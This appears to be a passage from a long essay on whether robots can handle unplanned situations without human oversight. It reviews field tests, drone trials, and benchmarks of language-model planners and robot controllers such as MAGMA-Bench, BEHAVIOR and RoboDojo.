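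*MOSAIC* reports that a wheeled robot called Husky completed six of its seven X-ray measurements of the ground's composition. But the soil was wet, and elements that the instrument can't reliably detect made up about 85 per cent of the result. The project's scientists found that the readings had little value, even though the robot had correctly recorded the measurements as completed.

The frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969, concerns what an action leaves unchanged. Driving to clinic 1 doesn't move the depot, cancel an order or change which crates are on board. In ordinary logic, none of this follows unless someone states it. With 20 actions and 50 facts, that could take nearly 1,000 statements. STRIPS avoids them by carrying every fact outside del(a) over into the new state by default, as the formula above shows. Raymond Reiter showed in 1991 how to keep descriptions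 similarly short within logic, so for many planning problems, specifying what stays the same is no longer an obstacle.

The default can still be wrong. The crate warms up during a detour, driving over debris may crack a vial, and the water may rise on the road back to the depot. A planner that carries over "the road is open" from an hour ago may send the robot into a flood. The robot could recheck every fact before each step, but it would have little time left for deliveries and still wouldn't check anything missing from the list.

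Both problems strongly support the first step of the argument, that complex missions produce situations nobody planned for. They give weaker support to the second step, that handling those situations takes general, human-like reasoning. A robot can often respond to a problem whose cause isn't in its plan, as long as the plan covers the symptom. If it can't cross the bridge, it can take the hill road without knowing whether the obstacle is a barrier, a fallen tree or a parked bus. Monitoring and replanning can therefore deal with many unforeseen problems.

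The remaining failures are those in which everything the robot monitors looks normal, as with the warm refrigerator and the wet soil. A human driver could easily miss the refrigerator too, but one who noticed the clinic's dark windows might ask about them, even without having been told that they could matter for the insulin. Making that connection takes broad knowledge of how the world works, and language models are one possible source of it. An engineer could instead fit the crate with a thermometer and an alarm, which would catch this failure but not those unrelated to temperature.

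### Making the mission smaller

Engineers don't have to list every condition in the world if they can choose which part of it the robot enters. The best argument against the second step is that engineers can narrow a mission until a written plan is enough.

*MOSAIC* shows how much a team of robots can do this way. In February 2025 its developers simulated a search for minerals on the Moon in a Swiss quarry, in an area of about 60 by 40 metres. They defined every objective as a point on a map with one of five types, such as exploring a spot or measuring a rock. People set the reward for each type of objective and each robot in advance, and the software subtracted penalties for distance and battery use. The software didn't estimate how much a particular rock mattered to the mission, because the developers considered that too complex for this project. The operator placed and adjusted the points,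 and a scientist chose exactly where to measure.

The robots chose among these points themselves at the mission level, the highest of three levels of control. When they needed help, the operator could drop to the task level or the driver level.

In the final test, which lasted 40 minutes, the robots completed 14 of 17 measurement tasks, or 82.3 per cent. The team reports an autonomy ratio of 86 per cent, which describes the robots' time, but supervising them took up 78.2 per cent of the operator's time. The autonomy ratio is generous, since it includes the time robots spent choosing their next objective. The team also counted these periods as downtime, which came to 52 per cent, or 37.8 per cent without Husky, whose software often failed to register that the robot was working.

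Much of the operator's work came from broken equipment. Water damage had disabled the only one of the five robots that could detect rocks automatically, so people had to create the points by hand. Another robot had software and network trouble. The operator spent 31.4 per cent of their time driving robots remotely, 27.3 per cent watching them and 19.5 per cent troubleshooting. A better reasoner would have helped with some of this, but it couldn't have repaired the water damage.

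Armed forces narrow missions in similar ways. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) describes an exercise on Salisbury Plain in England in which soldiers launched up to six drones at a time. Operators assigned the areas of interest and the mission profiles. The drones then divided up their sector, scanned it and sent back images, using what one soldier called "a pretty simple AI software".

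On 10 September 2026 the US Navy tested a system called CAMP with an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone that stood in for future autonomous aircraft. According to Ryan (2026), in *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft*, human planners set the aircraft's roles, timing, authorities and limitations before the flight, and CAMP translated these decisions into a form the aircraft could execute.

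InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a Swedish test in January 2026 in which a small drone chose its own target. Flying over a test range, the drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. People had defined the mission, set its parameters and started it, and a standby pilot never took over. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that the drone also relied on a map that people had drawn. A single strike on a test range is not enough to establish a success rate, but it shows that a machine can select a target by itself within a mission that people have mostly fixed.

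### What narrowing costs

Narrowing a mission usually makes it less useful. In the quarry, the robots took usable scientific measurements at only 7 of 32 targets, which the team attributes mainly to lack of time. For the flooded town, suppose the robot may set out only if the bridge is open, all orders are final and the streets are free of crowds. If these conditions are independent and hold on 70, 80 and 90 per cent of days respectively, the robot can work on about half of all days (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). In a real flood they wouldn't be independent, because bridges close, orders change and crowds gather on the same days, so the robot would stay in the depot when the clinics needed it most.

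Military planners face the same trade-off. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that plans for future drone warfare call for machines that reliably carry out missions on complex battlefields without human control. Today's drones can't do this consistently. Even if a commander limits a drone to a mapped area, the enemy can create conditions there that the planners didn't assume.

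The limits also have to hold during the mission. Someone may approve a route because the water is shallow, and a depth sensor can detect if the water rises an hour later. It is harder to build a sensor for whether a clinic still needs its medicine or why a crowd has gathered, so the conditions a plan was written for can change without triggering an alarm.

If the robot does notice, it needs something safe to do. Many spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering a safe mode, in which they stop non-essential work, point their solar panels at the Sun and wait for instructions. This works because waiting is usually safe for a spacecraft. It isn't safe during the engine burn that puts the spacecraft into orbit around a planet, so engineers design it to keep going through faults that would otherwise make it stop. The delivery robot has a similar problem for most of its journey, because the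 medicines keep warming while it waits for someone to answer.

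## Language models as mission planners

Language models learn a great deal about the world from text, which could help a robot handle conditions that its plan doesn't cover. To use this knowledge, engineers give a model a list of the robot's skills and have it choose which one to run next.

### Choosing from a list of skills

An early system of this kind was Google's SayCan. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used it to run a one-armed robot in an office kitchen. If someone asks a language model how to clean up a spill, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no help to a robot that hasn't got one. SayCan prevented such answers by not letting the model write freely. A language model can assign a probability to any continuation of a text, so the program had it score descriptions of the robot's own skills as possible next steps. This score measured how useful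 each skill would be for the instruction. A second network used the camera image to estimate the chance that the skill would succeed at that moment. The robot then ran the skill with the highest value of

usefulness to the instruction × chance of success now

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and there is no sponge in view. With invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success now | Product |
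|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Find a sponge | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Go to the table | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The language model scored picking up the sponge slightly higher than finding it, but the robot couldn't pick up a sponge it hadn't found, so it looked for one first. SayCan then added "find a sponge" to the text, scored every skill again, and repeated the process until "done" scored highest.

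In a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84 per cent of 101 instructions, and the robot completed 74 per cent. Without estimates of whether each skill would succeed, only 67 per cent of the plans were correct. In a real kitchen, correct plans fell to 81 per cent and completed instructions to 60 per cent, so the change of kitchen affected execution more than planning.

SayCan did worst on the 15 instructions that needed the longest plans. It planned 73 per cent of them correctly, and the robot completed 47 per cent. Most of these failures happened because the language model stopped early, for example after the robot had brought one of two objects. SayCan also could not reliably detect when a skill had failed.

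Newer planners get more feedback. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that follows continuous video, talks with people and calls skills as tools. These tools might include a VLA that moves the arms and a navigation program. Some other models write control code instead of choosing skills from a list. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), says users should not rely on Gemini Robotics ER 2 for safety-critical work, such as healthcare and transportation. The delivery in the flooded town would break that rule because it involves both.

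### Do language models plan, or imitate plans?

A language model trained on thousands of descriptions of kitchen work might reproduce the usual order of steps without working out whether each step makes the next one possible. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University and colleagues made this objection in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They proposed that language models suggest candidate plans and that separate programs, each with an explicit model of the problem, check them.

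Much of the evidence came from PlanBench, a collection of planning problems. In Blocksworld, one part of it, the solver moves three to five blocks, one at a time, into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problems with the words disguised, which doesn't affect a symbolic planner.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6 per cent of 600 plainly worded problems, but none solved even 5 per cent of those with disguised wording. GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the disguised problems when the prompt included a key for translating the words back. The paper concludes that such models work by "approximate retrieval", assembling answers from similar text.

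The same paper also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. It solved 97.8 per cent of the plain problems and 52.8 per cent of the disguised ones, but only 23.6 per cent of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps. It also produced full plans for 54 of 100 goals that no plan could reach.

PlanBench is now close to solved. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent on four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, and gained almost nothing from a pipeline that translated the problems into a formal planning language. GPT-5.4, however, did much worse without that pipeline.

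Much harder problems give a similar result. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, some with as many as 477 blocks, and used a separate program to check every plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

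Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often identified four of the eight domains despite the disguise, so familiarity may have helped it there. It never identified the other four, yet it solved only seven fewer tasks in total across those four when they were disguised. This is strong evidence against the view that language models can only repeat plans they have seen.

A language model may not always be the best planner for a robot. On 45 tasks modelled on planetary rovers, Gemini solved 16, while the classical planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A language model also doesn't guarantee a valid plan, and it uses orders of magnitude more energy than a classical planner.

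Long plans can also go wrong when every step is easy. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) tested reasoning models on simplified versions of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and found that performance fell consistently once a solution needed more than 25 moves. It suggests that more thinking time alone may not fix errors in counting and simple record-keeping. Yet the models that Corrêa and colleagues tested found valid plans of more than 200 steps. This may be because a plan for stacking blocks names a different block at each step, which helps a model keep its place, whereas in Sokoban it has to count a long row of identical moves.

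### Why a mission depends on task state

All of these problems describe the whole situation at the start, and only the planned actions change it afterwards. During a robot's mission, however, people add and withdraw requests.

Suppose the robot in the flooded town is driving to clinic 2 when the operator asks it to serve clinic 3 first and clinic 2 afterwards. When it leaves clinic 3, its cameras show one crate on board and an empty street. They would show the same if clinic 2 had cancelled, so the robot has to use the task state to determine whether it should drive to clinic 2 or return to the depot.

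Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, give a formal definition. They separate the physical state, such as where the crates are, from the task state

z = (G, R)

where G is the set of goals and R the set of rules that people have given during the mission. G covers suspended goals as well as active ones, and includes their priorities, how far each has got and which robot is responsible. A rule in R might be that clinic 3 always gets the refrigerated crate. The planner doesn't receive z. It has to infer it from the messages and reports that have arrived so far and from its own earlier decisions.

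Robots need to remember physical facts as well. *RoboCerebra* (Han, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated household tasks, averaging 9.1 steps, in which a robot may have to recall which cabinet compartments it has searched or what it put in a closed container. It compares language models using the same VLA for each, so that differences in the results would come from planning, memory and checking. Clumsy movements could still lower the robot's task success, but they could not affect a separate score for whether the language model's plan exactly matched a reference plan.

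### A test without seeing or steering

MAGMA-Bench, which Bernat and colleagues published in October 2026, removes perception and motor control from the planner's task. The planner receives structured reports, including the names of detected objects and whether each robot is busy. It responds by calling skills such as "take", "put" or "press", which a simulator carries out. It can start skills on several robots at once, write to the user, or wait. New instructions may arrive while robots are working, and the planner can cancel a skill in progress.

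The benchmark has 12 families of scenarios, among them laundry, making coffee, warehouse sorting and delivery, with one to three robots. Each job takes between 10 and 90 skills. From 99 basic jobs, the researchers produced 1,254 episodes by rewording the instructions and adding disturbances:

- **Mission update:** the user changes a rule, preference or assignment after work has begun.
- **Interruption:** the planner has to suspend one goal, deal with another and then resume the first.
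- **Failed execution:** a grasp or placement fails, or the detection system misses an object.
- **Combination:** several of these happen in the same episode.

An episode counts as a success only if the planner meets the whole objective, so the main score is full-task success.

Bernat and colleagues ran two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini Robotics ER 2, on a subset of 215 episodes to limit the cost. They ran more episodes with GPT to compare jobs for one robot with jobs for several. Without disturbances, GPT completed 73.5 per cent of single-robot episodes (25 of 34) and 74.3 per cent of multi-robot episodes (26 of 35), so having to coordinate two or three robots did not visibly lower its completion rate.

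GPT was less reliable at returning to suspended work. The researchers checked its action logs from the multi-robot episodes, including those with disturbances. It never wrongly reassigned or cancelled a robot after an interruption, but it successfully resumed only 12 of the 21 jobs it should have. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 37 to 76 per cent. Even 76 per cent would be poor for a robot that has postponed an insulin delivery.

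These failures don't seem to come from small errors that build up with each skill. GPT made an assignment that conflicted with the current task state in only 0.09 per cent of the calls the researchers could check. At that rate, a job with 50 calls would have about a 4 per cent chance of such an error, far below GPT's failure rate. Its success rate also didn't fall steadily as jobs got longer.

Across the models, 61 to 65 per cent of failed episodes ended with a message when the job required an action, or with no further progress. Bernat and colleagues consider these endings consistent with a planner declaring a job finished too early or forgetting to resume one. SayCan's early stops four years earlier were a similar mistake.

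### What each disturbance did

Disturbances lowered the success rates of both frontier models. To measure the effect on each model, Bernat and colleagues took the episodes it had completed without a disturbance and counted how many it still completed with one:

retention = episodes completed both ways ÷ episodes completed undisturbed

Gemini Robotics ER 2 retained more of its successes when skills failed than when users interrupted it, and it completed fewer episodes as jobs got longer. Sensitivity to mission updates varied by model.

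Interruptions are harder for the planner than failed grasps, plausibly because later reports may not mention the suspended job, so the planner has to keep track of it unaided. After a failed grasp, it receives a report that the object hasn't moved, which points to the next step.

The researchers also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 261,646 example decisions from 11 of the 12 scenario families. They tested it on all 1,254 episodes before and after the training:

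| Skills in the job | Full-task success before training | Full-task success after training | Average share of subgoals met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 2.4% | 72.7% | 80.4% |
| 16–30 | 1.7% | 39.3% | 66.6% |
| 31–45 | 1.6% | 32.4% | 52.7% |
| 46–65 | 0.0% | 30.0% | 53.4% |
| 66–90 | 0.0% | 21.9% | 37.2% |

Length explains only part of the fall from 73 to 22 per cent. The longest basic jobs also involve more than one robot more often (12 of 28, compared with 3 of the 13 shortest), and Qwen was very poor at coordination. Without disturbances, it completed 23 of 34 single-robot episodes, two fewer than GPT, but only 4 of 35 multi-robot ones. When a multi-robot episode was interrupted, it wrongly reassigned or cancelled robots in 22 of 27 decisions, and it successfully resumed none of the 12 suspended jobs.

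Job length has some effect of its own. Bernat and colleagues compared the shortest and longest undisturbed jobs within each scenario family and found that the average share of subgoals met was 1.5 to 30.1 percentage points lower on the longest jobs, depending on the model.

Qwen also retained much of its success rate when skills failed, although its training examples contained no failed skills. It completed 24 per cent of episodes on packaging jobs, the job family left out of its training, compared with 38 per cent on new jobs of the kinds it had trained on.

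### Giving the planner an accurate record

If planners fail because they lose track of the mission, giving them a correct task state should help. Bernat and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In the basic version, one copy of the model received the full history and chose the skills. In two other versions, one copy recorded the task state and another used that record to choose the skills. The recording copy either wrote a free-form paragraph at every step or maintained a structured list by adding and removing goals.

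Both versions did worse than the single copy. When the first copy left something out of the record, the second could not recover it. The researchers then replaced the first copy with a program that supplied accurate lists of completed and remaining goals, without revealing any goal the user hadn't yet mentioned. With these lists, the model did better than it had with the full history.

So in at least some of the failures, the model could have chosen the right skill if it had kept better records. The model also depended on old messages. In another experiment, its success rate on undisturbed episodes fell from 5.7 per cent with the full history to 3.0 per cent with only the last 32 messages and 1.0 per cent with only the last eight.

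The supplied lists probably also left the model with less interpreting of instructions to do, so better memory may not explain the whole benefit. The experiment used only a weak planner, and GPT-6.1 Sol might gain less. Still, the result suggests a practical remedy. In the flooded town, an ordinary dispatch program could mark each order as delivered, cancelled or postponed, and show the list to the language model before every decision. Turning a message such as "leave that one for now" into the right entry would be the difficult part.

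On a real robot, the record also depends on noticing what has happened. *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models with questions about images and video, mostly from real robots. On tasks with explicit goals, GPT-5 was right 73 per cent of the time about whether a step was complete. People scored 74 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. Models had more trouble identifying why a movement had failed. The best chose the right cause in 43.7 per cent of cases, close to the human score of 47.3 per cent, but most scored between 15 and 27 per cent.

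Gemini Robotics ER 2 has similar difficulty judging partial progress. Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five equal bands of progress, and the model placed video frames in the right band 57.4 per cent of the time. It was much better at finding important moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy.

A model can score well on planning tests without using images of the scene. In RoboBench, GPT-5.4 averaged 73.7 out of 100 for long plans without images and 70.9 with them. Apparently, knowing how chores usually go was enough to answer many of the questions. A robot that relied on such knowledge would plan well in an ordinary kitchen but miss anything unusual about the one it was in.

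### What remains of the third step

The third step of the argument for oversight was that robots either lack human-like reasoning or can't use it reliably where they act. MAGMA-Bench undermines the claim that they lack it. If we judge reasoning by results, a planner that completes about three-quarters of jobs with up to three robots has mission-level reasoning.

GPT-6.1 Sol failed about a quarter of the episodes in which no skill failed and no instruction changed midway. Poor manipulation and perception can't explain those failures, because the planner did not have to control the robot's hands or cameras. Better VLAs alone would therefore not make missions reliable.

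The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the frontier models ran on only 215 of the 1,254 episodes, with one wording of each instruction and a medium reasoning setting. The scores also depend on an automatic judge, gpt-oss-20b, which was the weak planner in the record-keeping experiment. Its rejections of written answers account for 19.6 per cent of GPT's failures and 5.2 per cent of Gemini's. Some of these rejections may have been mistakes, although judging an answer against a written rule is easier than running a mission. Even if all of them were mistakes, about four-fifths of GPT's failures would remain.

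MAGMA-Bench's published results do not include newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, all of which the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated in November 2026. These models may well do better, so 74 per cent is a poor estimate of the best that planners could manage by December 2026.

Bernat and colleagues compared the models only with one another. A human dispatcher managing three robots would also forget some suspended jobs, so the results don't establish that a person would do better. They do show that a person would need to check the orders even when no robot asks for help. A robot that stops at a barrier and asks for instructions alerts the operator to its problem, but one that reports the mission complete with clinic 2's crate still on board gives no sign that anything is wrong.

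## Joining reasoning to physical action

In MAGMA-Bench, a planner could call the skill "take" and the simulator carried it out. A robot's control system has to turn that decision into movement. Grounding is the link between a thought and the particular change of movement that carries it out. If the robot in the flooded town fails to lift a crate, the decision "retry the grasp" does little to specify what it should do differently. The hand may have come in too high, closed too early or aimed slightly to one side, and a retry that changes none of these will probably fail in the same way.

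Larchenko and colleagues found a clear case of missing grounding in their 2026 policy. In a task that involved boxing up books, the policy correctly estimated which stage it had reached but still sometimes tried to pick up the books before positioning the box.

Engineers connect reasoning to physical action in two main ways. A general-purpose model can write programs that call perception and motion tools, or it can diagnose a failure and send a correction to a learned policy, which continues to produce the movements.

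### Programs that call perception and motion tools

For their 2026 BEHAVIOR entry, Larchenko and colleagues built an agent around GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in September 2026. The agent has three tools. "Observe" returns pictures from the head and wrist cameras and the state of the robot's body. "Xyz" uses the depth image to give the position of every pixel relative to the robot. "Act" sends the robot one goal, such as a hand position, a gripper opening or a movement of the base.

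GPT-6 Astra writes short programs that call these tools. A program might find a cup in the picture, look up its position and send the hand there. Ordinary control software then moves the robot toward the goal in 30 small steps a second, and stops when the hand arrives, the movement stalls or it reaches a step limit. The model then gets a new picture and a report of what the movement achieved. Grounding happens through numbers, so "try again slightly lower" becomes a smaller height in the next call to "act".

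The team found that improving the agent's tools mattered more than changing the wording of its prompts. In an early version, the agent estimated positions from the picture alone and missed grasps by centimetres. With depth images, the worst error was about a thousandth of a millimetre, a precision that real depth cameras don't offer. Another early version carried out short batches of movements without checking them, and the model could not tell afterwards what had happened. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, an October 2026 paper on the interface between GPT-6 Astra and robots, reports a similar result. Its redesigned interface raised success by 14 per cent while the model processed 65 per cent less text.

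Before the evaluation, the agent also practised on training versions of each task, with human demonstrations to study and tools for saving and restoring the scene. It listed the hard parts, such as a grasp or a door, and tried them one at a time. When a part kept failing, it compared its own motion with a person's, changed what differed and tried again. When a part worked, it wrote down a recipe with the exact commands and measurements. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout. The agent kept what it learned in its notes and the conversation, and each evaluated attempt started from a fresh copy of both.

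### Sending a correction into the policy

Liang, Chen and colleagues took the other approach in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026). In their system, A2-MEAS, a learned policy called A2-WLA controls the movements. A general-purpose model called MetaBrain tracks the goal and intervenes when something goes wrong. Separate diagnostic programs check details of the scene, such as where an object is or whether it moves with the hand.

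Their main example comes from making pour-over coffee. The filter hangs from a support ring that should rest on the rim of the cup. Suppose one edge of the ring slips below the rim. If the robot keeps pushing down, it may wedge the ring or knock the cup. The recovery goes as follows:

1. The system detects the abnormal result, cancels the remaining movements and saves the recent images and commands.
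2. MetaBrain reviews everything the robot did between the last moment known to be good and the slip.
3. The diagnostic programs locate the filter and the cup, work out when the ring lost its support, and check whether the arm can lift it. If the hand hides the rim, the answer is "unknown", and the robot takes another look before doing anything.
4. MetaBrain writes an instruction to lift the ring, align it over the opening and lower it again, and states which frame of reference the directions use.
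5. The policy proposes the movement it would make next without any help.
6. A small network combines the instruction, the spatial evidence, the history and the proposal into a correction code, which changes the movement the policy generates.
7. The system checks joint limits and clearance, carries out the first part of the new movement and looks again. If the ring has its support back, the robot returns to making coffee. Otherwise the failed attempt becomes evidence for another try, with at most three physical retries and 60 seconds for each incident.

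The correction code is a set of learned numbers and has nothing to do with program code. In symbols,

c = E(u, G, R, Â)

where u is the instruction, G the spatial evidence, R the record of what the robot has done and seen, and Â the uncorrected proposal. The encoder E learns how to combine them. Halfway through the part of the policy that generates movements, an adapter C then adds an adjustment to the network's internal values h:

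h′ = h + α ⊙ C(h, c)

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment for each channel of the network, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. The same words can produce different movements because the code also depends on where the ring is and what the robot has just tried. The adjustment can also vary within a movement, so the hand can lift first and then approach again.

The adapter's training data leaves out situations that arise in use, such as dropped objects and awkward grips, because no demonstration contained them. Liang and colleagues had the policy propose movements at moments taken from human demonstrations, and kept the critical moments when its proposal differed most from what the person did next. MetaBrain described the required change in words, and the adapter learned to turn that description into the person's movement. The policy never executed the bad proposals, so the data doesn't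 include their results.

### The BEHAVIOR Challenge in 2025 and 2026

BEHAVIOR is the main public test of whether such systems can finish whole household jobs. Teams can run and tune their systems on public versions of each task. The organisers test the best entries on versions they keep hidden.

The 2025 edition had 50 simulated tasks. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winner, Larchenko's team, had a Q-score of 0.2605 on the public set and 0.2599 on the hidden set. It completed 12.4 per cent of the hidden attempts in full. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) had 100 tasks, including the original 50, and a tighter time limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* gives the final ranking on the hidden set:

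| Place in 2026 | Team | Method as listed | Hidden Q-score | Hidden full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The North Star | Hierarchical physical RSI | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2 | IF1001 | World-action model | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 3 | Cyber | World-action model | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 4 | Anyverse | A2-MEAS | 0.498 | 32.05% |
| 5 | Autolab | A2-WLA | 0.495 | 30.95% |
| 6 | XYRobot | VLA with RSI | 0.484 | 28.9% |

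RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. The label doesn't indicate how much the winner's result depended on reasoning during the task. A Huawei team called The North Star came fourth in 2025, with a hidden Q-score of 0.120.

On the 50 tasks that both editions used, IF1001 averaged 0.588 in its own public-set tests, more than twice the 2025 winner's score, so the higher scores don't come from easier new tasks. IF1001 didn't need a general-purpose model to reason about the job as it went along. It combined a world-action model with a small network that estimated progress and specialised versions of the policy for groups of tasks and for picking, placing, opening and closing. Improving the policy's skill by specialising it by task group raised full-task success on the public set from 21.3 to 26.9 per cent. Improving its knowledge of the task's progress, by replacing a simple clock with the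 network's estimate of the current stage, raised success only from 25.2 to 26.9 per cent.

The IF1001 team also calculated what it would have scored by taking the best result for every task version across all its past evaluations. Full-task success would have been 79.5 per cent instead of about 41. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) forbids submitting results assembled this way, but the figure means that the system, in one version or another, had completed almost four-fifths of the tasks at least once. Much of the remaining problem is getting the robot to do reliably what it can already do sometimes.

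A2-MEAS shows why public and hidden scores need to be separated. On the public set it reached a Q-score of 0.641 and completed 45.4 per cent of attempts, which would have put it close to the winner. On the hidden set it completed 32.05 per cent. Liang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to memory limits at the organisers' site, which forced them to replace the 27-billion-parameter MetaBrain with a 2-billion-parameter model that sometimes interrupted the robot for no reason. But their separate entry, a policy without MetaBrain, also fell from 40.6 per cent on the public set to 30.95 per cent on the hidden one. If the two tests used the same set of policies, most of the drop was unrelated to MetaBrain. A more likely cause is that the team used earlier evaluations to choose a policy for each task, and those choices may have suited the public versions better than the hidden ones.

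### How much the reasoning added

In the public-set results for A2-MEAS, one policy for all 100 tasks completed 27.2 per cent of attempts. Choosing among several specialised policies raised this to 40.6 per cent, and adding MetaBrain, the diagnostic programs and the correction code raised it to 45.4 per cent. By this rough accounting, specialisation added 13.4 percentage points, and reasoning and correction added 4.8. If the 1,000 attempts in each condition are treated as independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 4.8-point gain is about 0.5 to 9 points. On the hidden set, the smaller MetaBrain added 1.1 points, or 22 more completed attempts out of 2,000.

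Correction helped more on 12 tasks that the researchers chose for studying it. With the same policy throughout, it raised full-task success from 41.7 to 52.5 per cent. On new versions of those tasks, it raised success from 50.8 to 58.3 per cent. Almost all of the gain disappeared when the researchers removed the wording of the correction, the task text and the spatial evidence together, or when they cut the history down to the latest record. The adapter therefore needed both a description of what to change and a memory of what had gone wrong.

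The learned code may matter less than the system's name suggests. The researchers compared the code with a simpler method, in which a vision-language model specified a geometric adjustment and standard software calculated the joint angles. The two had nearly equal Q-scores, 0.611 and 0.608. Restating the instruction to the policy gave 0.567, compared with 0.531 for no correction. All three methods helped, as long as the correction reached the arm in a usable form.

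Advice about what to do next helped even less. In another experiment, a vision-language model repeatedly selected the subtask for the policy to work on. With the policy held fixed, this produced one more success in 120 attempts. Two schedulers that used the simulator's information about which subtasks were complete did slightly worse than giving the policy the whole task with no further instructions.

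GPT-6 Astra's results in the challenge look much more dramatic. On 14 tasks, the agent that Larchenko and colleagues built averaged a Q-score of 0.639, while their learned policy averaged 0.108. On installing smoke detectors, the agent scored 1.0 and the policy 0.10. The team had practised 27 tasks with the agent and kept 14. On each of these, either the agent had done better in trials or the policy scored about zero, so using the agent risked little. Choosing tasks this way favours the agent. It can do some jobs that the policy can't, but results on these 14 tasks don't show which is better in general.

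The agent's practice complicates its comparison with the policy less than it may seem to, because the policy had also trained on 200 demonstrations of every task. Practice does limit the claim that the agent improvises. When the team moved practice sessions to room layouts the agent hadn't seen, with only its notes to go on, 8 of 17 first attempts succeeded.

An advantage of 0.531 on 14 of the 100 tasks raises the overall average by about 0.07. The learned policy alone scored 0.392. The submission, which included only 106 of the 140 planned agent attempts, scored 0.446 and completed 27.3 per cent of attempts. The organisers didn't run it on the hidden set, so its ninth-place finish is based on public-set results.

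*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* provides better evidence for general-purpose models as robot controllers than the 14 selected tasks, because it reports results on all 100 tasks. It describes a system from SenseNova and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra controlled the robot, with reference material prepared from the demonstrations. The system attempted each task once and completed 37 per cent of them. With 100 attempts, that result is statistically hard to distinguish from the 41 per cent achieved by the second-placed system, which had learned its movements from 1,950 hours of demonstrations.

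How a robot's reasoning is connected to its movement can matter more than which model does the reasoning. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) compares two agent systems that used the same planner, Kimi K3, on five BEHAVIOR tasks. One completed 14 of 100 attempts, and the other, which was designed around diagnosing failures, completed 37. The learned policy π0.5 completed 7 by itself.

The link between reasoning and action can also fail completely. Before giving GPT-6 Astra full control, Larchenko's team had it take over only briefly, when another model detected that the learned policy was stuck. They found no gain attributable to these interventions. On two tasks that involved attaching parts, all eight attempts scored zero, even when the monitoring model had information from past failures about what to look for. After each recovery, control returned to the learned policy, which couldn't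 do the step that required precision.

### GPT-6 Astra in direct control

*RoboDojo* (2026) benchmarks robot policies in simulation and on real robots. The simulated part has 42 tabletop tasks for two arms. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (September 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues used RoboDojo to test whether a language model could replace the learned policy altogether.

At each turn, the model received three camera images and the positions of the arms, then chose a target for one or both hands. Standard software planned a path to the target and reported how far the hand ended up from it. The model could take up to 100 turns per attempt. It had no depth camera or ready-made grasping skill, and nobody had trained it on robot data for the test.

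GPT-6 Astra completed 472 of 2,100 attempts, or 22.5 per cent, and ranked above all 40 policies on the public leaderboard as it stood on 10 September. The best of them, DM0.5, completed 19.3 per cent on average. The two got there in very different ways:

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation to varied scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
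| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

The ranking needs some qualification because GPT-6 Astra received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the researchers didn't rerun the 40 policies with that text. Although GPT-6 Astra ranked first, it also failed more than three-quarters of its attempts. Still, the interface alone is unlikely to explain the result, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 completed only 0.9 per cent of attempts through the same interface.

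The split between reasoning and physical skill is sharper in individual tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 per cent of tasks that involved completing an equation, while no public policy solved any. It never inserted tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59 per cent of the time. The researchers describe one attempt at a tile game in which GPT-6 Astra picked out the tile that matched its opponent's move, the part of the game that requires reasoning. But it completed none of its 50 attempts, while the best learned policy completed 90 per cent.

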